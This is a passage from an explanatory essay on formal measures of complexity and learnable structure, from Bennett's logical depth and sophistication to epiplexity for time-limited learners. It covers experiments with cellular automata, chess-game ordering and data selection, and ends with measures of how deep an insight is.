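In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) argue that running time, which logical depth measures, is a doubtful substitute for complexity. Short, fast programs can produce very complicated patterns, as in Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton.

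### The slow growth law

Bennett wanted a measure of complexity that nobody could raise quickly. A flask of sterile nutrient fills with bacteria quickly only after someone adds the first one. He concluded that most of the complexity must already be in that bacterium, and that a billion descendants add little. His slow growth law states that a fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, although a process that involves chance may do so with low probability.

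The proof is short using the definition in Bennett's later post, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), where an object is deep if every fast program for it can be compressed by at least s bits. Suppose a short, fast process turns x into a deep object y. Any fast program for x, followed by this process, is a fast program for y, so the combination must be compressible by at least s bits. The process is too short to account for much of that, so the program for x must itself be compressible by nearly s bits. This holds for every fast program for x, so x was already deep. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof for infinite sequences.

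The law makes depth hard to inflate by simple methods. Copying a string many times or padding it with zeros or random digits hardly changes its depth. Other measures are easier to inflate. Bennett considered scoring an object by how much information its distant parts share, but breaking a pane of glass would quickly raise that score by creating a huge number of matching surfaces.

However, a small object can contain evidence of a very long history. Bennett picked up a pull-tab from a beer can outside the conference hotel and said it probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer. A visitor would learn much more from the Alhambra, the Moorish palace in Granada, than from a beer can. Yet when someone asked Bennett to compare the two, he answered that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much".

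Depth also doesn't add up across parts. Take a deep string x and a random string r of the same length, and let y be the string that has a 1 wherever x and r differ. On their own, r and y both look like coin flips and are shallow. Together they are deep, because anyone who has both can quickly recover x. An agent that scored its observations one at a time would miss this depth.

Some strings are deep even though there is hardly anything to learn from them. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) describes a way to construct one for any computable time limit. For a limit of 2^1,000,000 steps, it is the first million-bit string that no program shorter than a million bits can print within the limit. Such a string exists because there are more million-bit strings than programs shorter than a million bits. A short program can find it by running all of those programs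 for that many steps, so the string has low Kolmogorov complexity and enormous depth. Anyone with less time than the limit could not compress it at all, and would learn no more from it than from random noise. Someone with enough time would learn only that it is the first string to pass this test.

### A description in two parts

Sophistication comes from an idea that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov presented in talks in 1973 and 1974. Moshe Koppel later named it and described it as the least amount of planning that must have gone into a string. The description of a string x has two parts. The first part is a program that lists a finite set S of strings, including x, and then halts. This program gives the structure. The second part gives the random details by stating the position of x in the list, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S.

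Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* gives the example of a record of observed planets. The laws of gravity and a few parameters belong in the first part of the description, and the measurement errors in the second.

Let K(S) be the length of the shortest program that lists S. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) for which the two parts together are nearly as short as the shortest program for x:

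soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }

The next table gives suitable sets for four strings of a million bits.

| String | Set S | Bits for the position |
|---|---|---|
| 0101… | this string alone | 0 |
| Tosses of a fair coin | all million-bit strings | 1,000,000 |
| Tosses of a biased coin, with 110,000 heads | all million-bit strings with 110,000 ones | about 499,900 |
| Rows of rule 110 | this string alone | 0 |

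A short program can list each of these sets, so all four strings have low sophistication. Sophistication has an advantage over Kolmogorov complexity for the biased coin in the third row, which Kolmogorov complexity put halfway between order and randomness. The structure in that string is little more than the number of heads, which takes about 20 bits to write down.

But rule 110's output scores as low on sophistication as 0101… does. The set can always consist of the string x alone, so sophistication can never be much greater than K(x), and any string with a short program scores low.

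Strings with high sophistication exist, and in some of them nearly every bit is structure. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes them as a third category between patterned and random strings, and notes that constructing them takes uncomputable processes. Such strings exist only because the program that lists S has to halt. If it could run forever, a short program could list all strings with a complexity of at most K(x), and this set would serve as S for any x.

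The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a close relative of sophistication called effective complexity, which uses a probability distribution in place of a set. The effective complexity of x is the complexity of the simplest distribution that has x as a typical outcome and whose own complexity plus entropy is close to K(x). Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, report that it agrees with sophistication up to terms of order log n, where n is the length of the string.

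They also prove that sophistication and logical depth are nearly the same when measured on a common scale. To convert a running time to bits, they take the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long before halting, which is the inverse of the Busy Beaver function. The two measures then agree to within terms of order log n, in both the values and the allowances.

A string with a sophistication of 10,000 bits is therefore so deep that its depth has no practical meaning. Its near-shortest programs run for about as long as the longest-running halting program of 10,000 bits, and that time grows faster than any computable function of the program's length. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) likewise shows that strings with high effective complexity take a very long time to compute.

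### What nobody can compute or prove

No program can compute either measure. An agent can at least keep improving its upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity by finding better compressions. Sophistication is harder even to approximate, as Aaronson and colleagues point out. Estimating it means searching simultaneously for a good set and a short way to pick out x from that set.

A different problem with logical depth, according to Bennett, is that nobody can prove a shallow string is shallow, though an exponential amount of work is enough to prove that a deep one is deep. A short program that is still running may eventually output a string that looks like noise, so an agent could never prove that static is shallow. *Feasible Depth* studies weaker versions, one based on simple machines with a fixed number of states and another on polynomial running time. Trivial and random sequences are still shallow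 in both, and both obey a slow growth law.

Nobody can prove that a string has a high sophistication score. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem shows that, for any sound formal system, there is a constant L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. This limit exists for much the same reason that K is uncomputable. Without it, a short program could search for a proof that some string has a complexity above a billion bits, and then print that string.

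Finzi and colleagues apply the theorem to sophistication. Since a very sophisticated string must have high Kolmogorov complexity, nobody can prove that any particular string has sophistication much above L. They put L at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, about as much as a paragraph of plain text, whereas leading AI models encode terabytes.

Both measures also depend on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs. Changing it can affect running times much more than program lengths. Bennett's example is a machine that takes t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t. In the same discussion, someone asked him about a computer that prints the human genome whenever the user presses H. Bennett replied that nobody could fairly call that computer simple, and that even then complexities would differ only by a rather large constant. The genome has about three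 billion letters, so the constant could be as high as six billion bits. A constant that large doesn't affect a theorem about ever longer strings, but it could determine the result of every comparison an actual agent makes.

The allowance c can matter even more. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) shows that, for some sequence of strings, raising a suitably chosen allowance by one bit lowers the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function. Sophistication is unstable too. For any large allowance c, there are infinitely many strings whose sophistication falls by at least three quarters of their length when c grows by a small multiple of log c.

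One remedy is to add the allowance c to the sophistication and take the smallest value of c + soph_c(x) over all c, which researchers call coarse sophistication. Another is to describe each string by a curve that shows its sophistication for every c. The curve describes the string more accurately than a single number does, but an agent would still need a rule for deciding which of two curves is better.

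### Epstein's argument about strings in nature

Epstein (2024) argues in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* that highly sophisticated strings don't turn up in the world, which is a stronger claim than saying nobody could prove that they do. He starts from a set that Gács, Tromp and Vitányi constructed in 2001.

Suppose K(x) = k. Run all programs of up to k bits side by side, and list the strings they output in order of appearance. Let N be the length of the complete list. Write N and the position of x in binary, with the same number of digits. They agree for the first m digits, and then the position of x has a 0 where N has a 1. The set S consists of all strings whose positions begin with those m digits followed by a 0.

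A program given k and the m shared digits can list S and then halt, because N is larger than all these positions. Describing S therefore takes little more than m bits, and specifying x within S takes about k − m more. The total is about k bits, which is nearly as short as possible, so the sophistication of x is at most about m.

The halting sequence is an infinite string that records whether each program halts. Anyone who had it could work out N, and from N the m shared digits, and would then need only about k − m more bits to describe x. The halting sequence therefore contains about m bits of information about x, and a string can be sophisticated only if it shares a lot of information with the halting sequence.

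Epstein rules this out in nature by assuming the Independence Postulate of the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Suppose an n-bit mathematical statement defines one sequence, and k bits of directions, such as an internet address, are enough to find another in the physical world. Under the postulate, the two share less than k + n + c bits of information, where c is a small constant. The halting sequence has a short definition, so any string that someone can find by following short directions shares little information with it and has almost no sophistication.

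Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that, within obvious limits, every trade-off between the complexity and size of S occurs for some string. If Epstein is right, nearly all of this variety exists only in pure mathematics.

The postulate is an assumption about physics, and Epstein himself says it conflicts with the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics. Measuring the spins of a million electrons would create a world for every possible result. In one of them, the results would match the first digits of a number that encodes the halting sequence, and short directions would be enough to find those digits.

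But much of the conclusion holds without the postulate. Epstein cites a theorem about programs that use randomness to generate strings. The probability that such a string has m more bits of information about the halting sequence than the program itself has is at most a constant times 2^(−m). If nature works like a short program with random events, its products are almost certainly unsophisticated. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, agree that coin tossing and other random experiments produce only unsophisticated strings, apart from very unlikely exceptions, but they consider whether other strings appear in the real world a philosophical question. According to Vitányi, Kolmogorov also had doubts about this.

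Epstein concludes that dividing a string into a model and noise requires "substantial limitations" on which models are allowed and how they can be encoded. If every finite set is allowed, each natural string fits some simple set almost perfectly, so no natural string can disprove the theory, and the theory gives no information about the structure of these strings.

One restricted class he mentions is Markov chains, which predict each bit from a fixed number of bits before it. These can fail badly. The sequence 1 10 11 100 101…, which counts upward in binary, contains every short pattern about equally often in the long run. A Markov chain with a short memory would eventually predict it no better than coin flips, even though the pattern is easy to continue. Designers who restrict the models therefore also decide which patterns the agent will count as structure.

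### What unlimited time removes

*Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* gives a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a string that is harder to construct than a random one. A mathematician could learn a great deal from such a proof. But a program could go through all possible proofs in order of length and print the first that works. This program needs only the axioms, the rules of proof and a statement of the hypothesis, so the sophistication of the proof it finds cannot be much greater than their combined length. The proof's logical depth could still be high, because the search would take so long.

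Aaronson and colleagues met the same problem when they simulated cream mixing into coffee. Their automaton starts with a layer of cream on a layer of coffee and mixes them at random by a simple rule. People find the half-mixed state, with its tendrils of cream, more complex than the beginning or the end, but sophistication is almost certainly low at every stage. This is because S can be the set of all states about as probable as the present one, which a short program can list.

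For their experiments, they therefore blurred the picture of the cup and measured its compressed size. When the particles of cream and coffee interacted, this size rose and then fell, as they had hoped. But they had to choose how to blur the picture. They justify smoothing over neighboring regions by arguing that physical forces act locally, though they say they would prefer a measure that identifies randomness without such a choice.

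They also suggest limiting the computing time, as the definition of epiplexity does. Their argument that the coffee cup is unsophisticated then no longer holds, because a program that has to finish quickly may be unable to list all the states the cup could have reached.

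## Measuring structure for a learner with limited computing time

The rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started from those rules, played against itself without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any human player. It stored what it learned in a neural network with tens of millions of parameters, yet it learned almost nothing by the classical measures of information.

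Applying a deterministic function f to data cannot increase their Shannon entropy. It can increase their Kolmogorov complexity only by about the length of the shortest program for f:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

A short program can carry out all of AlphaZero's training, so the finished network has low Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues begin with this paradox, which also applies to mathematics, where mathematicians keep learning from their axioms without receiving any new information.

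### Why an ideal reasoner has no insights

The paradox comes from assuming that the learner has what philosophers call logical omniscience. In probability theory, a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of everything that follows from them, including theorems nobody has proved yet. When it reads a proof, the theorem has a surprisal of log 1/1 = 0, and the agent's beliefs don't change, so its information gain is also zero. This is why the ideal knowledge-seeking agent had nothing to gain from a Rubik's Cube.

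Real learners have limited computing time. Someone who knows the eight bits of rule 110 and the starting row has enough information to determine every later cell. But they won't know the color of a cell in row 1,000 until they have done hundreds of thousands of lookups, and they may never have noticed the diagonal stripes. A measure of insight therefore has to account for how much computing the learner can do.

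Compression progress rewards a particular agent for such discoveries after it has made them. Finzi and colleagues instead wanted to measure how much any learner with a given amount of computing time could discover in a body of data.

### A two-part description with a time limit

The measure is called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Like sophistication, it is the length of the structural part of a two-part description, but it includes a time limit and uses probabilities.

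Let X be the data, treated as a random variable, and let T be the time limit. A program P qualifies if, within T steps, it can calculate the probability P(x) of any possible data x, and can also generate samples with those probabilities. Among all qualifying programs, P* is the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the expected length of the data when encoded with its predictions. If several programs tie, the shortest wins. The epiplexity of X is the length of the winning program, S(X) = |P*|. The time-bounded entropy is the other term, H(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], which is what remains unpredictable.

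The next table gives invented figures for a source that produces a million bits from a random starting state.

| Program | Length (bits) | Expected code length (bits) | Total | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | Yes |
| Contains the common patterns | 5,000 | 700,000 | 705,000 | Yes |
| Contains rarer patterns as well | 60,000 | 600,000 | 660,000 | Yes |
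| Contains many exceptions too | 200,000 | 550,000 | 750,000 | Yes |
| Simulates the source step by step | 500 | 300 | 800 | No |

Within the time limit, the third program has the lowest total, so the data have an epiplexity of 60,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 600,000 bits. With unlimited time, the simulation would have the lowest total, and the two figures would fall to 500 and 300 bits. Similarly, a short chess program that searched every possible continuation would play perfectly but take far too long, so a player with limited time needs the millions of parameters.

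Simply adding a time limit to sophistication would not work. In one common definition of sophistication, the structural part is a program that must halt on every input, and the random details are its input. This rules out a general interpreter, which may never halt because it runs whatever program it receives. But with a time limit, the interpreter can stop when the time is up and so qualify as the structure of every string. All strings then get nearly the same low score.

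### Pseudorandom data

A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time program can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage ε. (A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is only a little higher. The complexity stays low even if we count only programs that run quickly, because the generator is fast.

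Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial-time observers, the n bits of output satisfy

H > n − 2 − nε and S ≤ c + nε

for a constant c. The time-bounded entropy is nearly as high as it can be, and there is almost no structure.

To see why, suppose a fast program encoded the generator's output in noticeably fewer than n bits. It would have to give unusually high probabilities to the strings the generator produces. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most one in 1,024 n-bit strings can have a code of n − 10 bits or fewer. If the generator's strings had such short codes more often than that, the program would be a fast test to tell them from coin flips, and by definition no such test exists. That gives the result for entropy. The result for epiplexity follows because treating every bit as a coin toss takes only about n bits in total, program included. The encoded output takes nearly that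 many bits under any fast program, so the program that minimizes the total must be short.

The theorem resolves part of the paradox. For an observer with limited time, a deterministic program has turned 256 unpredictable bits into almost a million. But this new information is all noise, so the theorem doesn't explain how AlphaZero learned something useful.

Proving that data can have high epiplexity is harder. Finzi and colleagues use a counting argument to show that, for some sources, it grows at least in proportion to log n, but the argument doesn't identify any particular source. Each sample in their construction is a random string followed by a version of it scrambled with a fixed secret key. A fast program that contains the key can predict the second half of every sample, and there are too few very short programs to do this for every possible key. The structure in this proof is therefore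 a random key, which is not really the kind of lesson Yudkowsky had in mind.

### The assumption about one-way functions

These results assume that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no polynomial-time program can find an input that produces a given output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is an open problem.

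The theorems do not depend on the exponential time hypothesis, a related assumption that the worst-case running time of every algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The hypothesis is relevant because inverting any function that is easy to compute can be turned into a 3-SAT problem.

However, a running time such as 2^√n grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than any exponential function. The encyclopedia article *Exponential time hypothesis* says that the hypothesis could be false while P still differs from NP. The theorems on epiplexity need only functions that no polynomial-time program can invert, and such functions could exist even if the hypothesis is false. Some stronger assumptions need the hypothesis to be true, such as the existence of functions that take exponential time to invert even though their circuits are only proportional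 in size to their inputs.

### Reading structure from a training curve

Searching through all fast programs is impractical, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. Their simplest estimate uses the training curve, which shows how a network's loss falls as it trains. If the network gave the i-th piece of data Zᵢ the probability Pᵢ(Zᵢ) just before training on it, and P_M is the final network, the estimate is

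S ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

This is the area under the training curve and above its final value. It is also the agent's total compression progress, without subtracting the size of the compressor.

Suppose three networks each read 5,000 tokens, with the following average losses in bits per token.

| Data | First 1,000 | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Estimated epiplexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
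| Repetitive | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Random | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Structured | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 6,500 |

For the structured data, the average losses per block exceed the final loss of 3.25 by 3.75, 1.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 bits per token. These differences add up to 6.5, and multiplying by 1,000 tokens per block gives an estimate of 6,500 bits. If training had stopped after the third block, the estimate would have been 4,000 bits.

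Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why this estimate is not rigorous. It is the difference between two upper bounds, which need not itself be an upper bound. The argument behind it also shows that a program of about this length exists, but not that the program is fast enough.

A more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student network on text that a teacher network generates. A sender can transmit this text instead of the student, and the recipient can rebuild the student by repeating the training. Any typical sample of the teacher's text will do, so each step takes only about as many bits as the divergence of the teacher's predictions from the student's. Adding up these bit counts gives the length of an explicit program with a known running time. Requential coding is two to ten times slower than the simple estimate. The simple estimate usually gives values several times higher,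 but the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

Finzi and colleagues also apply the simple estimate to published findings on how language models improve with more data. With their formula and figures, a trillion tokens of text would have an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits given unlimited computing time. That is about 3% of the total description, and the rest is unpredictable detail. The theorem guarantees only that epiplexity grows in proportion to a logarithm, and the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40.

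### Three automata

In the experiment with rules 15, 30 and 54, transformers (the kind of network behind language models) had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. For each rule, Finzi and colleagues also estimated the epiplexity of 100 million tokens of results, given the starting rows.

Rule 15 had low epiplexity and low time-bounded entropy. Under this rule, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's color. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, so a network only has to learn to copy the starting color of the cell 48 places to the left, wrapping around at the ends of the row.

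Rule 30 had the highest possible entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 had moderate entropy and high epiplexity, because its patterns contain moving structures that a network can learn to recognize and follow.

Only rule 54 gets a high score, although almost the same program generates all three datasets. The earlier measures of structure could not produce this result. It also resolves the rest of the paradox, since a deterministic rule has produced something that a limited learner can study at length. But rule 30's score depends on what these transformers could learn. Researchers believe that rule 30 is hard to run backwards, but no one has proved that every fast learner must fail to predict it.

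### Learning more than the source contains

A limited learner may even need a longer program than the one that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery, in which a reader who can predict the murderer's name must have worked it out from the evidence. The author can avoid that work by choosing the murderer first and inventing the clues afterwards.

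They tested this with sequences of eight symbols, in which the probability of the next symbol depends on the current one. Each sequence had its own random table of these probabilities. When a network could see the whole table, it only had to look up the probabilities, as the generating program did. When it could see none of the table, it had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence, which the generating program never did. When it could see part of the table, it learned to do both, and those datasets had the highest epiplexity.

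### Chess in reverse

The order of the data can matter a lot to a learner with limited computing time, although it makes essentially no difference to the amount of information as Shannon and Kolmogorov measure it. A learner that reads two large primes can easily predict their product, but it may have no practical way to predict the primes if it reads the product first.

Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any one-way function that permutes the set of n-bit strings, the time-bounded entropy of an input-output pair is higher when the output comes first. For any constant c, the difference exceeds c log n once n is large enough. They also trained networks on eight steps of rule 30. The networks learned to predict the later row from the earlier one as well as is theoretically possible, but they fell short of that limit when predicting the earlier row from the later one.

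The theorem is about unpredictability, so the researchers used chess to see whether the order of the data also affects structure. They trained transformers with between 1 million and 160 million parameters on Lichess games. One version of the data put each game's moves before its final position, and the other reversed that order. Working out the position from the moves only requires applying each move in turn, while guessing the moves from the position requires some idea of how games develop.

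Putting the position first gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. With little computing, the difference disappeared, probably because the networks learned only superficial statistics that both versions share.

They then trained a 10-million-parameter network of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the network that had been given positions first was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. This supports the idea that it had learned more about positions, although a difference on one of two tasks is limited evidence.

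### Does more structure help with new tasks?

Finzi and colleagues found the most epiplexity in web text, less in chess games and the least in small photographs, where over 99% of the information was random. This fits the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested the connection more directly. They trained language models on five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between estimated epiplexity and average accuracy on seven other tasks. With only five data points, a correlation that high would occur by chance about one time in twenty. When they used expected gains in epiplexity to choose training data for a larger model, its average accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier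 method and 42.2% without selection.

They also trained a model to write text for another model to learn from. After each batch, they rewarded the writer according to how much the learner had improved at predicting everything the writer had produced so far. They rewarded one comparison writer for text with low perplexity, which is easy to predict, and a second for the learner's improvement on the latest batch alone.

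| What the writer's reward measured | Perplexity of its text | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| How predictable the text was | 5.8 | 46.8% |
| Learning on the latest batch | 169.7 | 0.2% |
| Learning on all batches so far | 58.2 | 0.7% |
| (Real web text) | 25.4 | 3.4% |

Rewarding predictability led to repetition, and rewarding learning on the latest batch led toward noise, perhaps because a learner can improve on a random batch by memorizing it. Testing on all earlier batches prevented both. The learner benefited only slightly, though. Its average score on seven language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7, but text from a writer that received no training raised it to 76.0. Su and colleagues acknowledge that such differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

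*PRECOCIAL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 26 programs that generate artificial training data. Models trained on data with higher epiplexity later predicted Wikipedia text better, with a rank correlation of 0.64, while time-bounded entropy made no difference. But epiplexity was less useful for comparing similar programs. In two of three automated searches for better programs, an intermediate program had more epiplexity than the final one, although the final one worked better. Epiplexity may therefore be precise enough for an agent to use when choosing a subject to study, but too imprecise for choosing the next exercise.

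### What the agent already knows

Using epiplexity as the test for complex novelty excludes both repetition and noise. But the test should also accept whatever the agent can still learn, and the basic definition fails this requirement because it doesn't depend on what the agent already knows. For example, new rows from rule 54 have the same epiplexity for a beginner as for someone who has studied the rule for years.

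Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version, S(X | m), which is the length of the extra program an agent needs to predict X, where m describes what the agent already knows. This length would be close to zero for an agent that has mastered rule 54, and just as low for Peer's 162,329th table leg. They leave one use of this version, choosing what an already trained model should learn next, to future work. An agent also can't generally calculate conditional epiplexity by subtracting one unconditional value from another.

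Conditioning treats deduction sensibly, because an agent that knows only the table for rule 54 still has much to learn about what happens after 48 steps, unless it has time to run the rule. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) makes a similar point about simulated market crises. A learner who sees only the simulated prices may have to discover how falling prices force investors to sell. If the learner also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices can collapse.

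Other work from 2026 tries to measure only what is new. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, define the epiplexity an agent acquires in one episode as the information it gains about its environment beyond what it already had. Their definition relies on a benchmark that specifies what there is to know, which an agent exploring the real world doesn't have. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) scores a language model's answers by comparing how hard they are to predict against the average from the previous round of training. This takes little computation, but an average can't show which lesson the model has already had. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither of Finzi and colleagues' estimates naturally provides a signal that is quick to compute for each batch of training data.

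### Where the estimate and the definition disagree

The training-curve estimate can also give a high score to trivia. A network that trains on the answers to a long series of questions about randomly chosen entries in the directory of random telephone numbers gradually memorizes the directory. Its loss falls from 33 bits per answer to zero, and the area under the curve is at least about 33 bits for every entry.

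The epiplexity is almost zero under the definition, because a very short program can treat each number as random the first time it appears and store it for later use. This takes no more bits in total than including the whole directory in the program.

The definition seems right about the directory, but the same reasoning raises a problem for other data. A short program could also train a neural network as it reads the data and use the network to predict what comes next. The program would be only as long as the training procedure, however much the network learned. If such programs had the lowest totals, almost all data would have low epiplexity. The results with requential coding suggest that this doesn't usually happen, because describing an already trained network generally takes far fewer bits than a learning program loses to poor predictions while it learns. But the score then depends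 on how efficiently someone can describe a network, as well as on how much there is to learn.

### How the score changes with computing time

More computing time usually increases the amount of structure measured, but it can also reduce it. Finzi and colleagues showed this with rule 54 over 64 steps. Some networks predicted the last row directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row along the way. At smaller computing budgets, the direct networks did best, and epiplexity rose with the budget. They probably learned to recognize more and more of the moving structures and what happens when these collide. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, most likely because these networks had learned to run the rule itself.

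By this measure, the data have less structure for a learner who can find and run the rule than for one who must rely on a long catalog of collisions, even though a person would probably regard finding the rule as the greatest insight. Finzi and colleagues expect such reversals to be uncommon in natural data, where running the underlying laws would take far too much computing.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found another rise and fall in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. When language models solved programming problems written by other models, measured epiplexity first increased with the size of the solver and then decreased. They think the largest solvers memorized the problems instead of learning their structure. When a model trained repeatedly on problems it had written, the epiplexity of those problems fluctuated sharply from round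 to round instead of growing.

An agent using epiplexity therefore has to specify a computing budget. Its own budget is the natural choice, but its assessment of an activity can then change whenever it gets a faster computer. Rule 30 might no longer count as noise, and rule 54 might become trivial. This is reasonable for a test that is supposed to depend on the learner, although it rules out a permanent list of interesting activities.

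### Structure that may not matter

Epiplexity measures how much structure data contains, regardless of what that structure is about. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model can learn a great deal from data with high epiplexity without learning anything useful for a particular task. Liu and colleagues make the same point about self-play, and add that the measure is too recent to have been widely validated.

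An agent that looked for complex novelty using epiplexity alone would have no reason to prefer a theory of disease to an equally long catalog of the collisions in rule 54. Noguer i Alonso deals with this problem by counting only the structure that improves predictions of a chosen target, such as investment returns, after deducting the length of the model. That works for an investor, who knows what to predict, but an agent looking for complex novelty has no such target.

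## What makes a lesson deep rather than trivial

Someone who works out that 845 times 109 is 92,105 has learned something new, but it isn't an insight. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky uses this product as an example of what might be left to learn once the deep insights and then the shallow ones had run out. A test that accepted every learnable lesson would accept this product and all the others, along with the endless telephone directory.

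Yudkowsky calls an insight deep if it makes many later problems easier. An agent could try to measure depth in this sense, because it depends on what the lesson does for the agent afterwards.

### Savings on later problems

The most direct method is to compare the cost of solving problems with and without the lesson:

depth = Σ w(p) × [cost of p without the lesson − cost of p with it]

The sum runs over problems p, and w(p) is the number of times the agent expects to meet p.

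Suppose an agent expects a million questions, each asking for the product of two random three-digit numbers. It can multiply on paper in about 20 steps, or recall a stored answer in one. The pair 845 and 109 comes up about once in 405,000 questions, so storing its product will save about 47 steps in all. Now suppose the agent has not learned to multiply on paper and can only add the larger number to itself repeatedly, which takes about 400 additions for a typical pair. Learning the paper method would then save about 380 steps per question, or 380 million in all, which makes the method about eight million times as deep as the single product.

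How deep a lesson looks depends on the weights w. For a shop that orders 109 items at $845 every morning, the product is worth remembering. But an agent that chose its own problems could keep setting itself 845 × 109, and the answer would come to look very deep. Counting each distinct problem only once would prevent that, but the agent would then need a rule for when two problems are the same, which is as hard as deciding when two activities are the same.

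It is also difficult to judge a lesson by its uses because most of them lie in the future. Apollonius wrote his treatise on the ellipse around 200 BC, and in 1609 Kepler announced that planets move in ellipses. An agent judging the treatise by its uses in physics would have had to wait eighteen centuries.

A research paper's citations give a rough count of its later uses. *TastyBench* tries to measure research taste by asking language models which of two summarized papers collected citations faster. The models were quite bad at this, but the benchmark's developers suspect citation rates are a flawed measure of taste.

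Comparing the effort needed with and without a lesson also misjudges its depth when lessons overlap. Someone who knows two equally good ways to solve a Rubik's Cube loses nothing by forgetting one of them, so the comparison gives each a depth of zero. The Shapley value from game theory would split the credit by averaging a lesson's contribution over every combination of the other lessons. Even with 31 lessons, there are about a billion combinations for each one.

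### Concepts that shorten many solutions

Yudkowsky suspected that a growing mind would have to combine what it learned into larger and more powerful concepts, or it would be overwhelmed by unrelated memories. Library learning is an attempt to do this for programs. A library learning system collects solutions to many problems, looks for parts they share, and names the most useful ones so that later solutions can use them as single steps.

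*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known example, a system that searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. It then rewrites those programs to expose common parts, and adds a part to its library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the programs. It also trains a neural network to predict which library entries a new task will need. On tasks with lists of numbers, DreamCoder formed the concept of a maximum, used it to define the nth-largest element, and used that to sort a list. The sorting program would have been far too long to find by blind search if it had been written in only the original basic operations.

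If a part is L symbols long, naming it costs L symbols once and each use costs c symbols, so n uses save

n(L − c) − L

A sequence of 12 turns on a Rubik's Cube can swap two pairs of pieces. If the sequence appears in 40 solutions and each use of its name takes two symbols, naming it saves 388 symbols. If it appears only once, naming it adds two symbols. The formula therefore excludes facts that are used only once, such as most products of three-digit numbers.

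But it also favors trivial abbreviations. A name for "turn the right face, then the top face" saves only one symbol per use, but if that pair of turns occurs 5,000 times, the net saving is 4,998 symbols, far more than the 12-turn sequence saves.

Counting search effort instead of symbols corrects this. With 18 possible turns at each step, a blind search for the right 12-turn sequence has about 10^15 candidates to try. Once that sequence is in the library, it is one of 19 options. The name for two turns only replaces a search through 324 pairs. Counting search effort also shows how trivial entries slow later searches. With 19 options instead of 18 at every step, a blind search for a 20-step solution that doesn't use the new entry takes about three times as long. DreamCoder limits this slowdown by trying the most likely entries first, but a million stored products would still slow the search.

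Library learning has a more serious problem with parity, one of Yudkowsky's own examples of a fundamental lesson. Parity shows that some positions have no solution, so it never appears as a step in a solution. A system that looks only for common parts of successful solutions would not find it. Yet parity can save an unlimited amount of searching, as it might have done for the young Yudkowsky, who spent months on a Cube that could not be solved.

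### A proof that became 200 times shorter

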